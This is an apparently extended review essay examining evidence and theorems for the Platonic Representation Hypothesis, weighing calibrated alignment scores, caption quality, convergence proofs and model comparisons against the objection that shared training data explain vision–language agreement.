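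$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

In an invented example, a small model has a CKA of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large model has a CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.42. The large model's raw score is a quarter higher, but both calibrated scores are about 0.14, so the apparent convergence is due to size.

In EPFL's results for the 204 model pairs from the 2024 comparison, the effect of calibration depended on the type of measure. CKA's correlation with the language models' capability ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation for Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of vectors onto the other and measures the misfit, fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. When the researchers compared the distances between close neighbours, and not only which items were neighbours, they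 found no alignment after calibration. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

With *k* = 10 and 1,024 items, "local" refers to the same broad neighbourhoods as in the original study. Koepke and colleagues point this out, and regard the neighbour agreement that remained and the global agreement that disappeared as two views of the same coarse overlap.

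Calibration also does not address the shared-data objection. Shuffling the captions breaks the link between each picture and its text but does not change how the models were trained. If two models agree because they learned from the same websites, their agreement disappears when the captions are shuffled, just as it would if they had both learned about the world. A calibrated score above zero therefore rules out only chance and size as explanations.

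### Neighbours, links and distances

Two replies dispute what the calibrated scores show about the overall layout. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* argues that the EPFL comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour score is based on which items are grouped together locally, whereas CKA is based on numerical similarities across the whole set. To separate the effect of scale from that of numerical values, the study adds a measure based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all items into one network. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

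This score was significantly above chance for all 204 pairs after calibration and generally rose with model size, so agreement seemed to extend beyond local neighbourhoods. It weakened quickly once the links also had to have similar lengths, which means the models agree far more on which items go together than on how far apart they are. Under a lenient length requirement, the tree score kept 83% of its value and the neighbour score 86%. Under a requirement a hundred times stricter, each kept less than 6%, and the rise with model size flattened.

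Shi and colleagues accept the measurement but not the inference that the models share global structure. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In their vision–language pairs, such links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so the tree score mostly repeats the neighbour score with *k* = 1. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size. The evidence for shared global structure is therefore weak.

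Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration should have removed the CKA trend. The threshold τ is set by the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which can grow faster with model size than the real score does. In the LLaMA family, calibrating the best layer pair changed the rank correlation between score and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, turning a rising trend into a falling one. In the Pythia family, the correlation only fell from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested. They tested only three LLaMA sizes, too few for a firm conclusion about that family, but the result is enough to reopen the question of global convergence.

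The same paper also compares results with and without a step in the 2024 procedure that clips extreme values in the vectors before scaling them to equal length. At the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, the rank correlation between model size and neighbour score was 0.84 with clipping and −0.92 without it. The CKA trend also reversed. This result covers one model family at one depth, and a few extreme values may well distort the unclipped vectors. Still, a trend whose direction depends on clipping is weak support for any explanation of why models converge, whether that explanation is reality or shared data.

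### Stronger models and better captions

The newest language model in the main 2024 comparison dates from 2023, so its prediction can be tested on later models. Koepke and colleagues measured how well 55 language models agree with DINOv2 on the original 1,024 items. They fitted a line to the models from the 2024 study and checked whether it predicted the agreement of models that surpass Llama 3 70B, the strongest of that set, on at least one benchmark.

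With capability measured by tests of science, general knowledge, logic and arithmetic, the line failed to predict the new models' agreement, which had levelled off. Its R², a measure of fit that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average, lay between −1.75 and −0.58. Leaving out models with further training on instructions or reasoning did not improve the fit, and neither did using larger versions of DINOv2. The old trend partly continued on HellaSwag and WikiText, two tests closer to plain text prediction, with R² values of 0.30 and 0.49. Koepke and colleagues give these tests less weight because recent models score near the top of them, but one could object that the 2024 claim was about text prediction.

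Gallery size also affects the trend. With a million items and *k* = 10, stronger language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2, but the trend returned when *k* was 1% of the gallery. Therefore, only the broad agreement improves with capability.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann et al., 2026) attributes the weakening to poor captions. Wikipedia captions are short and often describe little of what the picture shows. The team measured how closely 21 language models agreed with DINOv3 on several datasets, then correlated that agreement with the language models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 on the Wikipedia pairs and 0.26 on CC3M, where it was not statistically significant. On DOCCI, whose captions are long, detailed and written by people, it was 0.66. Length does not explain the higher correlation on DOCCI, which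 was still 0.59 after a language model had cut the captions to a tenth of their length.

These findings contradict Koepke and colleagues less than they seem to. Herbst and colleagues calculate their correlation across old and new models together, from BLOOMZ to Qwen3. That correlation would be positive even if agreement rose among the older models and then levelled off, as Koepke and colleagues report. Refuting the levelling-off would require showing that agreement rises among recent models alone. Some of the newer models may also have trained on DOCCI's captions, which the oldest could not have done because DOCCI appeared in 2024. The result for shortened captions makes this a less likely explanation for the rise, because their wording differs from the original captions.

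The correlation also depends on which capability is tested. On DOCCI, agreement correlated at 0.73 with scores on ARC, a science test, but not significantly with scores on GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems. Herbst and colleagues suggest that MMLU and ARC draw on knowledge of the world that vision models may represent similarly, while arithmetic does not. This result fits the hypothesis, but it fits the shared-data objection equally well, because a model that has absorbed more encyclopaedic text would both answer more factual questions and place more Wikipedia-like captions near related ones.

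Better captions and text models built for comparing meanings also raise agreement. On COCO and DOCCI, pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, about twice the 2024 maximum and higher than the score for CLIP's image and text networks, which were trained to match each other. Two models of the same modality scored about 0.5. All these figures come from galleries of 1,024 items with *k* = 10, so they show that broad agreement is stronger than it appeared with the original captions, but they don't show that it extends to fine detail.

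Huh and colleagues argued that two models can agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information, and found that agreement rose as captions became more detailed. If short captions were the only thing limiting agreement, long enough captions should remove that limit.

### Agreement within a category

ImageNet can be used to test that idea because its labels separate differences between categories from differences within them. Koepke and colleagues had Gemini describe ImageNet pictures in up to 500 words and compared DINOv2 with 12 language models. They used the agreement between two good vision models as a ceiling. They measured agreement with both CKA and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of items by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings.

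| What the measure compares | Vision–language agreement as a share of the vision–vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| Main directions of variation (CKA) | 83–92% |
| Ranking of all pairs (RSA) | 51–58% |
| Ranking of pairs within one category (RSA) | 77–85% |
| Ranking of category averages (RSA) | about 84% (0.79 against 0.94) |

Longer captions raised agreement up to about 100 to 250 words, but it then levelled off well below the ceiling. Agreement among language models on the ranking within categories was 0.94 to 0.98. Koepke and colleagues conclude that each kind of model represents fine detail consistently, but that the two kinds arrange it differently. They found further support by reducing each representation to its broadest directions of variation. With only three directions, the vision–language correlation was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 as they restored the rest, while agreement between models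 of the same modality stayed flat.

Relative to the ceiling, agreement within a category is about as high as agreement on category averages, which does not fit neatly with the summary that models share coarse structure but not fine structure. The low figure comes from ranking all pairs of pictures. With a thousand categories, only about one pair in a thousand comes from the same category, so most of the disagreement must concern individual pictures from different categories, such as whether a particular dog is closer to a particular bus or boat. Averaging each category removes these individual differences, which would explain why agreement is so much higher on the averages than on all pairs.

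The result within categories also depends on the source of the captions. Gemini, which was trained on both images and text, selected which details of each picture to mention. A language model that reads 500 words of Gemini's description therefore receives many visual judgements already made. The 77–85% figure estimates how well a language model can arrange pictures that a multimodal model has described, and may overstate how well it would do with descriptions from an independent source.

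Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, also argue against fine-grained agreement. They ask whether a linear map, a fixed rule that rotates, stretches or flattens a space, could turn a vision model's representation of every concept into a language model's representation of the same concept. They prove that an exact map exists only if every linear relation in the vision model also holds in the language model. For example, if "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in the vision model, the same must be true in the language model.

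They then show that such relations often fail to carry over. Using 15,455 analogies of the type "Paris is to France as London is to the UK", and pictures of each concept, they counted how often the right answer was among the ten nearest concepts. It was for more than 75% of the analogies in text models and less than 45% in vision models. However, the analogies favour text, because researchers originally devised them for word vectors and a few photographs represent a country poorly. Real representations also satisfy these relations only approximately, so the proof does not determine how good an approximate map could be.

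The direct comparison of similarities by Gideoni and colleagues is a poor guide to the effect of modality. On COCO, the typical difference between a vision model's similarities and a text model's was about three times the baseline, which was the difference between two models of the same modality. But the baseline pairs were closely related, consisting of two sizes of DINOv3 and two versions of one small text model. DINOv3 and CLIP's image network, which are both vision models, differed by about eleven times the baseline, far more than the vision and text models did. The measure seems to respond strongly to how each model's similarity values are spread.

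The experiment with held-out concepts is more convincing. Gideoni and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model by training on image–text pairs, after removing every pair about certain concepts, such as pizza and umbrellas. Each model already represented these concepts. If the two models' representations had the same detailed layout, a connection learned from other concepts should have matched pictures of pizza with the word "pizza". The largest combined model named the missing concepts in 21.5% of test pictures, against 87.3% with the full training data. A smaller system that only had to select the right text from 1,000 candidates, and so did not have to generate the missing words, did even worse, with 3.8% against 81.0%. This suggests that the larger model did not fail merely because training on captions without the word "pizza" discouraged it from writing the word.

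Gideoni and colleagues attribute the mismatch to differences in the information each modality carries. If a picture filled with a single shade of green is captioned "green", the caption omits the exact shade, and even a larger model cannot recover it from the caption. They conclude that a strong version of the hypothesis is false at any scale, but say that partial alignment probably holds.

### How much of this could shared data explain?

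Koepke and colleagues remark in passing that the broad agreement is "expected from overlapping internet data". Their experiments vary the gallery, the models and the captions, but not the overlap between training sets, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

Shared human categories are a plausible explanation for the agreement between vision and language models. People photograph dogs, churches and aeroplanes as recognisable kinds of thing, and they write about them as kinds too. The names of these kinds also guided the choice of training images for the ImageNet models and DINOv2. Two models could agree on the nearest 1% of items because both learned these conventions. But dogs also look and behave alike whether or not anyone sorts them, so a model that learned about dogs from unsorted records might group them in the same way. Both explanations therefore predict broad agreement.

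Agreement about similarity within a category would be more informative than agreement about the categories themselves. Suppose independent writers each described one of a hundred photographs of Labradors in full. The shared label "Labrador" would not determine which two were most alike. If an image-only model and a text-only model with no common sources ranked the pairs by similarity in the same order, they would have to give similar weight to posture, light and setting, which a shared naming convention is unlikely to produce. Other habits could contribute, since people like to photograph Labradors on beaches and also write about them there. The test would be weaker still for CLIP, which may have learned these finer correspondences from captions that the language model was also trained on.

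This kind of agreement is in dispute. It nearly vanishes in a gallery of 15 million items with Wikipedia captions as queries, but looks substantial within ImageNet categories when Gemini supplies the descriptions. If it proves weak, the hypothesis loses its best evidence against shared conventions, but that would not be evidence for the shared-data objection. Models that learned about a real world through cameras and captions could also agree on kinds and differ on details, because images and captions preserve different details.

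## Mathematical arguments: what data the convergence theorems assume

The agreement scores fit both explanations, so several researchers have instead tried to derive convergence from explicit assumptions. Every derivation requires an assumption about how the two training sets are related, and the strength of the shared-data objection depends on that assumption.

### From co-occurrence to a common kernel

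Huh and colleagues start from an idealised world, a sequence of discrete events that follows an unknown probability distribution. An observation turns an event into pixels, words or another kind of record. This mapping is deterministic and one-to-one, so the same event always produces the same record and different events produce different records. A picture of a barking dog and the words "the dog barks" are then two records of one event.

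Two events co-occur if they happen within a fixed time window of each other. Let *P*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that a randomly chosen co-occurring pair consists of *a* and *b*, and *P*(*a*) the overall frequency of *a*.

The learner in this world is contrastive, which means that it learns to tell two kinds of pairs apart. Positive pairs co-occurred, while negative pairs combine two events picked independently. The network scores each pair by the inner product of its two vectors, and training pushes the score up for positive pairs and down for negative ones. If a share *q* of the pairs is positive, Bayes' rule gives the best possible score:

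$$\langle f(a), f(b) \rangle = \log \frac{q\,P(a,b)}{(1-q)\,P(a)\,P(b)} = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \log \frac{q}{1-q}$$

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of *a* and *b*, the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. It is zero for independent events and negative for events that occur together less often than they would by chance. The second term is the same for all pairs. With enough data and training, the learner's kernel therefore equals the PMI plus a constant.

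Only some tables of numbers can arise from inner products. Huh and colleagues prove that this one can if the world is smooth enough, which roughly means that each event co-occurs with itself far more often than with other events. Their proof also requires that no two different events co-occur more often than they would by chance. This is a strong restriction, but they present it as only one example of a sufficient condition.

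Now suppose that one learner trains on pictures and another on sentences. Because observations are one-to-one, two pictures co-occur exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do the two matching sentences. Writing *x* for pictures, *y* for sentences and *z* for events, this gives

$$\langle f_X(x_a), f_X(x_b) \rangle - c_X = \mathrm{PMI}(z_a, z_b) = \langle f_Y(y_a), f_Y(y_b) \rangle - c_Y$$

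where $c_X$ and $c_Y$ are constants. The two learners end up with the same kernel, although neither received the other's data. Huh and colleagues support the argument with a small study of colours in images and text.

The derivation covers learners that contrast items within one modality, such as SimCLR for images and SimCSE for sentences. Most models in the 2024 comparison, including the language models and CLIP, were trained with other objectives. Huh and colleagues cite other work in which predictive learners, such as language models, also learn co-occurrence, but the exact result does not automatically apply to them. In a simplified model, Shi and colleagues prove that, given enough data, two learners with different contrastive objectives agree on the order of distances but not on the distances themselves.

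### The sampling premise

The proof assumes that images and text have the same co-occurrence statistics. A one-to-one mapping from events to observations guarantees this only if both training sets record the same stream of events and use the same time window for co-occurrence. But a photograph captures an instant, while a paragraph may cover a whole day.

The proof assumes that both learners sample from the same distribution, so it cannot rule out shared sampling as the cause of their agreement. That distribution does not have to be the world's. If both learners train on events that people chose to publish, then by the same algebra both converge on the PMI of published events. Huh and colleagues allow for this by letting an event be any variable that indexes observations, "with no further physical meaning".

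An invented example, not taken from the 2024 paper, shows what happens when the sampling differs. Suppose a market sells 200 pieces of fruit, and each record of a piece lists its kind and colour. The middle column of counts shows an archive that has lost half of its banana records at random. The last column shows the records of writers who mention every green banana and every yellow lime, but only one in eight yellow bananas and one in nine green limes.

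| | All fruit in the market | Half the banana records lost | Writers prefer the unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow banana | 80 | 40 | 10 |
| Green banana | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Yellow lime | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Green lime | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| PMI of banana and yellow | 0.58 | 0.88 | −0.18 |
| Odds ratio | 36 | 36 | 0.5 |

In the full market, 40% of the records are yellow bananas. Half the fruit are bananas and 45% of all the fruit are yellow, so the share would be 22.5% if fruit and color were independent. The PMI is the natural logarithm of 0.4/0.225, or 0.58. The odds ratio compares the odds of yellow for bananas (80 to 20) with the odds of yellow for limes (10 to 90), which gives 4 ÷ 1/9 = 36.

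Losing half the banana records changes the PMI but not the odds ratio, because the share of yellow among the banana records stays the same. The writers' preference for recording unusual fruit changes both. A text model trained on their records would associate yellow more with limes than with bananas, and would disagree with an image model trained on the whole market. If photographers had the same preference, the two models would agree perfectly, but both would wrongly associate yellow more with limes.

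The same distinction holds in general. Let *s*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that a pair gets into the training data, *P*′ the distribution in that data, and *C* the share of all pairs that get in. Substituting *P*′(*a*, *b*) = *s*(*a*, *b*)*P*(*a*, *b*)/*C* into the definition of PMI gives

$$\mathrm{PMI}'(a,b) = \mathrm{PMI}(a,b) + \log s(a,b) + \log\frac{P(a)}{P'(a)} + \log\frac{P(b)}{P'(b)} - \log C$$

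If people select items one at a time, *s*(*a*, *b*) is the product of one factor for *a* and one for *b*. Its logarithm is then the sum of one term for each item, and these terms cancel in every odds ratio. These terms can still reorder an item's neighbours and so lower the mutual nearest-neighbour score, but the centring step in CKA removes them.

If people select combinations, log *s*(*a*, *b*) does not split, and the structure itself changes. The odds ratio is multiplied by

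$$\frac{s(a,b)\,s(a',b')}{s(a,b')\,s(a',b)}$$

For the writers this factor is (1/8 × 1/9)/(1 × 1) = 1/72, which reduces 36 to 0.5. An image set with many cats and a text corpus with few could therefore still support the same relations between things. But if the people producing the images and text choose to record different combinations, the two sources could not support the same relations unless the learner somehow corrected for that selection.

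*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) formalises a version of the hypothesis that doesn't need the sampling premise. In this version, a separate generator produces each kind of data from one underlying space and may shift the distribution. Models then converge only if they learn to invert each generator, including its shift. According to the paper, most recent methods for aligning representations implicitly assume that learning inverts such a process.

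### Many tasks, capacity and simplicity

None of the three informal reasons for convergence (many tasks, capacity and simplicity) depends on the PMI derivation. How to interpret each one depends on whether it predicts convergence on the world or on the training distribution.

In the argument from many tasks, Huh and colleagues say that as data scales, a model that reduces its average error on the dataset also reduces its average error on "reality". This is right if the dataset is a random sample of reality. For a web crawl, statistical theory supports only the conclusion that error will fall on more pages from the same kind of crawl. A model trained on ten times as many travel blogs would learn more about what travel bloggers record. The paper's limiting case is broader and includes "the entire internet and all offline scientific measurements". Data that broad would correct many of the web's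 omissions, but increasing a model's size alone does not supply it.

Huh and colleagues expect larger models to exaggerate social biases less and to reflect the biases of their data more accurately. This prediction fits convergence on the training distribution better than convergence on the world. If it holds, a model trained on the unusual fruit would approach a PMI of −0.18, not 0.58.

Larger networks are more likely to reach the best solution, but that solution also depends on the data and the objective. If the image set and the text corpus have different optima, larger models should reach their own optima more reliably, and extra capacity could even make their representations less similar. Two small models might both represent bananas and yellow as unrelated because neither had learned much, then diverge as they grew.

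A bias toward simplicity narrows the choice among solutions that fit the same data. Huh and colleagues connect this bias to reality by suggesting that the fundamental laws of nature may be simple, so a simple model of the data would also resemble the world. A defender could strengthen this argument by pointing out that photographs, weather records and private letters each have their own quirks, so the simplest joint account of all three may well be one world observed in three ways. But that applies only to a model trained on all these sources. If a model is trained only on images, the simplest account of its photographs may include the photographers' habits.

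### Models that fit the same distribution

Older results in statistics use the term "identifiable" for a model whose internal quantities follow uniquely from the distribution that it fits. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove a weaker property for a large family of networks, which includes many image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2. These networks choose an answer *y* for an input *x* from a set *S* with probability

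$$p(y \mid x, S) = \frac{e^{f(x) \cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in S} e^{f(x) \cdot g(y')}}$$

where *f*(*x*) is the representation of the input and *g*(*y*) that of the answer. In a language model, *x* is the text so far and *y* the next token.

Take two networks, one marked with a prime and one with a star, that assign the same probabilities to everything. Their probability ratios for any two answers *A* and *B* are then equal too. The sums in the denominators cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

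$$(g'(y_A) - g'(y_B)) \cdot f'(x) = (g^*(y_A) - g^*(y_B)) \cdot f^*(x)$$

If the vectors have *M* entries, *M* sufficiently different pairs of answers give *M* such equations. Solving them yields *f*′(*x*) = **A***f*\*(*x*), with a single invertible matrix **A** for all inputs, so the representations are the same up to a linear map. The theorem requires enough distinct answers, at least *M* + 1 for a classifier. A linear map can stretch some directions more than others, so two representations may be related in this way and still give an item different neighbours.

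The theorem's premise that two networks assign equal probabilities is also an assumption about their data. There is reason to expect two networks to assign the same probabilities if they fit the same distribution, with the same inputs and possible answers. A language model and an image model share neither inputs nor possible answers. Two language models trained on different corpora have the same kind of input, but the theorem predicts agreement only to the extent that the corpora imply the same next-word probabilities.

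Roeder and colleagues tested the result on finite data. On the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, pairs of networks became more linearly similar as the training set grew and as the hidden layers widened from 64 to 8,192 units. In four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were more similar than earlier ones, as expected, because the theorem covers only the last layer. The models in each experiment were trained on data from the same source, so similarity grew with scale under the conditions that critics regard as a confound. Roeder and colleagues also warn that the theorem could "fix" biased representations for particular datasets and tasks, giving them a false appearance of objectivity.

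### A perfect result for recoded data

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) explains a stronger result, first stated in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025). According to its abstract, two networks "trained on different data" learn the same representation in every pair of layers, up to a rotation and a change of scale.

The networks are deep linear networks, in which every layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Fixed matrices before and after the trainable layers stand for the rest of a larger architecture. Such a network has infinitely many equally good solutions, because multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse changes the representation between them but not the output. Almost none of these solutions agree with another network's.

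Training selects among them. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights in small steps on random batches of data. To a first approximation it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \eta\, \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \ell\|^2$$

where ℓ is the error on one example, η the step size and ∇ℓ the gradient that drives each step. The second term favours solutions with small gradients. Among the equally good solutions, it selects one representation that is unique up to rotation and scale, and this representation does not depend on how the input was encoded.

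"Different data" here means only that network A trains on inputs $Z_A x$ and network B on $Z_B x$, where $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are invertible matrices and the samples $x$ and their labels are identical. For example, one network might receive photographs as red, green and blue values, and the other the same photographs as brightness and colour differences. This is the strictest form of item overlap, and the two inputs differ much less than a picture and a sentence do.

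Ziyin and Chuang show how the result fails when the data differ in other ways. If each network's inputs contain features that the other's lack, and the labels depend on those features, the representations no longer match perfectly. Recoding the labels also breaks the match, which matters for vision and language because an image model that fills in patches and a language model that predicts words have different targets. Weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, breaks the result even with identical samples.

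Ziyin and Chuang attribute the convergence in their theorem to the training algorithm and to none of the three pressures in the 2024 paper. This adds a possible cause of agreement besides reality and shared web data. Their proof holds for any linear relation between inputs and labels plus random noise, including one that an experimenter made up, so two networks can agree perfectly without representing anything real.

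### A theorem for joint-embedding models

The most direct attempt to prove the hypothesis is *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026), which studies joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA learns to give similar vectors to two related inputs, called a positive pair. A second term in the objective stops it from giving every input the same vector.

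As in the 2024 argument, the theorem assumes that the world has a finite set of states and that each modality renders every state without losing information. Positive pairs come from a probability distribution over pairs of states. The theorem also assumes that all modalities share this distribution, and that the training objective has a best solution that is unique up to rotation. Since a lossless rendering only relabels the states, training on any modality is then the same optimisation problem, and separately trained networks learn the same representation up to rotation. For an idealised objective, the solution is unique in this sense if the table of how often states co-occur has a clear gap between the patterns that the network keeps and those it drops.

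The sampling premise is now explicit, and Balestriero and LeCun also examine what happens when it fails. Let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be the two modalities' tables of co-occurrence, normalised for how common each state is, and let δ be the gap in the second table. For representations $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$, one form of their bound is

$$\min_{Q} \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\Phi_1(z) - Q\,\Phi_2(z)\|^2} \;\le\; \frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\delta}\, \|K_1 - K_2\|_F$$

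The left side is the typical distance between the two representations of a state after the best rotation *Q*. The norm on the right is the square root of the summed squared differences between the tables. If the gap is large, small differences in what the two sources pair together therefore cause only limited disagreement. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the actual error never exceeded 18% of the bound, so the bound is loose.

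Of the results discussed here, this bound comes closest to describing separate sources, but it still assumes that each state is equally common in both modalities. The archive that lost half its banana records violates that assumption, even though its odds ratio is unchanged. The bound also doesn't show whether a match between the tables comes from the world or from a shared habit of selection.

### Which pairs a network learns from

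Balestriero and LeCun divide positive pairs into good views, which are two observations of one scene, such as two people's captions of a photograph, and bad views, which are two corrupted copies of one observation, such as one caption with different words hidden. Bad views of a caption share its wording as well as its scene, and a network that uses part of its vector to encode wording has less left to match with images. Next-token prediction resembles the use of bad views because it pairs the start of a document with its continuation. This comparison is a heuristic, and Balestriero and LeCun present the expected weakness of language models as a prediction to test.

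When views are bad, the content of the training data also determines which states become linked. For example, two alt texts for different products may share a brand name, and a network that hides most of the other words will treat them as related. Literal descriptions of what is visible create fewer such links.

In their largest experiment, Balestriero and LeCun trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters on texts about 940 million web images. Each image had its original alt text and two descriptions by an image captioner, and texts about the same image formed the positive pairs. They compared the encoder with DINOv2 on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs from the 2024 study, again using ten neighbours.

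| Text model | Training | Agreement with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 109M encoder | Different texts about one image | 0.184 |
| 109M encoder | Next-token prediction on the same texts | 0.111 |
| 109M encoder | Two masked copies of one text | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Next-token prediction on general text | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | Next-token prediction on general text | 0.151 |

The small encoder processed 116 billion tokens, and the two large models processed 15 to 18 trillion. Comparing them is hard because the small encoder trained on descriptions of images, while the large models trained mostly on other text. The small encoder's training text also contains information from images, since the captioner processes images with a version of CLIP. In a smaller comparison, the score was 0.107 with the captioner's descriptions and 0.060 with a text-only paraphrase in their place. At least 43 of the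 test captions appear among the training texts, although removing them changed the scores of the nine text models checked by at most 0.002. The figure of 0.184 is an average of three training runs, and a fourth run with a different setting reached only 0.121.

The first three rows are more informative because they all use the same encoder and texts. Agreement rose by two thirds when the pairing changed from next-token prediction to different texts about one image, so shared sources alone cannot determine the score. But grouping texts by image gives the network information about the images that ordinary text lacks, namely which descriptions belong to the same scene.

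A smaller experiment is closer to the theorem's conditions. Balestriero and LeCun trained an image encoder from scratch on 29,000 Flickr photographs and text encoders on the captions of the same photographs. Agreement between the image and text encoders was 0.062 with good views, 0.047 with bad views and 0.042 with next-token prediction. Chance agreement was 0.010. Giving the next-token model two captions of each image raised its score only to 0.043, so the extra information did not help without the matching objective. The photographs and captions came from one source, as the theorem requires, so the experiment does not show how much agreement would remain with captions from elsewhere.

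They also trained image encoders on video clips, using either different frames of a clip or different crops of one frame as positive pairs. The encoder trained on frames agreed better with text, but DINOv2, which also learned from crops, agreed better with the encoder trained on crops (0.144 against 0.132). So two vision models can agree more because they share a training convention, even when that convention makes them agree less with language.

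## Comparisons of released models that differ in training data

How much two networks agree depends on how they were trained as well as on their training data. Researchers can separate these influences without the expense of training new models by comparing existing ones. They give the same test items to networks that differ in training data, objective, architecture and size, measure the alignment of every pair, and check which differences predict the alignment scores. If pairs with similar training data agree more than other pairs, the result supports the shared-data objection.

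Comparing released models cannot isolate the effect of training data, because developers usually change several things at once. When Meta moved from DINO to DINOv2, it replaced ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs with 142 million images, but it also revised the training objective and trained larger networks. If DINOv2 agrees better with language models than DINO does, any of the three changes could be responsible.

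A few released models come close to a matched pair that differs only in training data. For example, OpenAI and LAION each released a CLIP model with the ViT-B/32 architecture, trained on different datasets. But LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to choose which image–text pairs to keep, so a high alignment score between the two models would not show that independently gathered data lead to the same representation.

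Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, try to separate the factors statistically. They used 24 models: six language models, six text-embedding models (which turn a text into one vector, usually for search), six image models and six image–text models. Each image–text model gave two sets of representations, one for images and one for text, so there were 30 sets and 435 pairs. They fitted a ridge regression, which keeps coefficients small when predictors are correlated, to predict alignment from properties such as size, depth, modality, release year and amount of training data. For both text and images, alignment rose with the amount of training data of whichever model in the pair had less.

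This regression does not test the shared-data objection, because its data variables measure how much data each model was trained on, not how much of it two models share. Two models trained on the same trillion words would get the same entries as two trained on different trillions. The image counts also seem to mix units. DINOv2's entry, 142 million, is its number of images. The entries for MAE models, which trained on 1.28 million images, are in the hundreds of billions, so they must count image patches over many passes through the data. The coefficients for image data therefore deserve little weight. Each of the 30 representations also appears in 29 pairs, so the 435 scores contain much less information than 435 independent scores would.

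### The 78 vision models of 2024

Huh and colleagues compared models with a much wider range of training data. They grouped 78 vision models by competence, measured as average performance on the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), a varied set of image tasks. They then calculated the average neighbour overlap within each group, using photographs from Places-365, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and beaches. The most competent models represented the photographs in similar ways, while the weak ones varied much more.

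The paper takes this as a sign that models converge as they become more competent. But in this set of models, competence is probably tied to the kind of training data. The 17 vision transformers were trained on large collections of photographs, while some of the small networks were trained only on program-generated patterns, such as coloured shapes or noise, which puts them at a disadvantage on tasks about photographs. The strong group would then consist mainly of networks trained on web photographs, often the same ones, and the weak group would include networks trained on patterns that have little in common even with one another. Strong models would therefore agree more than weak ones even if competence itself had no effect on convergence.

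Defenders can reply that the hypothesis predicts this result, because photographs carry information about the world and noise patterns don't, so networks trained on photographs become both competent and alike. That is plausible, but a comparison of photographs with noise patterns leaves open whether the photographs must come from the same sources. The 17 transformers also share an architecture and are larger than most of the other networks, which could raise their agreement further.

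A better test could use the existing models. Some networks trained on synthetic images will do better on VTAB than others. If the better ones also agree more with networks trained on photographs, competence predicts agreement even without shared photographs. Repeating the analysis with only the photograph-trained networks would show whether the trend holds when all the training data are of one broad kind.

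Huh and colleagues themselves cite a 2022 study of a related question, in which Conwell and colleagues found that training data had a large influence on how well networks match representations in the brain.

### Training objective or training data

The choice of test images can also affect which models appear similar. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the similarities between models on one set of images carry over to another. For example, model A might be more similar to B than to C on photographs of birds, but more similar to C than to B on satellite images. Consistency is high when the pairs of models that are most similar on one image set are also most similar on the others.

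This consistency depended strongly on the training objective. Similarities among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, carried over better from one test set to another than those among classifiers or image–text models. The link between representational similarity and task behaviour also varied with the test set, and was strongest for image sets from a single domain. These results are a reason for caution about the 78-model comparison, which measured alignment on one collection of scenes.

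The finding concerns how consistent the similarity between models is across test sets, so it does not mean that the objective matters more than training data for how much two models agree. A group of models can have consistently low similarity, or similarity that is high on one image set and low on the next. Bangachev and colleagues nonetheless cite the study as showing that similar objectives increase alignment. Varying the test images, as the study did, also does not change where the training images came from.

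*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) compares training objectives more directly. Three of its vision models had the same architecture and size and were trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images. AugReg learned from labels with strong image distortions, DeiT learned to imitate a trained classifier, and DINO learned without labels. AugReg agreed best with language models. Since the images were the same, the training method must account for at least some of the difference.

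The effect of more data was less clear. Agreement with language models was higher for DINOv2 than for DINO, but lower for the AugReg model trained on ImageNet-21k than for its counterpart trained on the much smaller ImageNet-1k. He and colleagues say that with only seven vision models they cannot cleanly separate the effect of the training objective from that of the data distribution, and that doing so would take a systematic experiment.

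### Corpora that share no items

The same paper says that vision-only and language-only models train on "massive but disjoint corpora". Its main vision model is DINOv2, and its main language models are BLOOM and OpenLLaMA. Their training corpora differ in modality but may overlap in source, because all three include material from crawled web pages.

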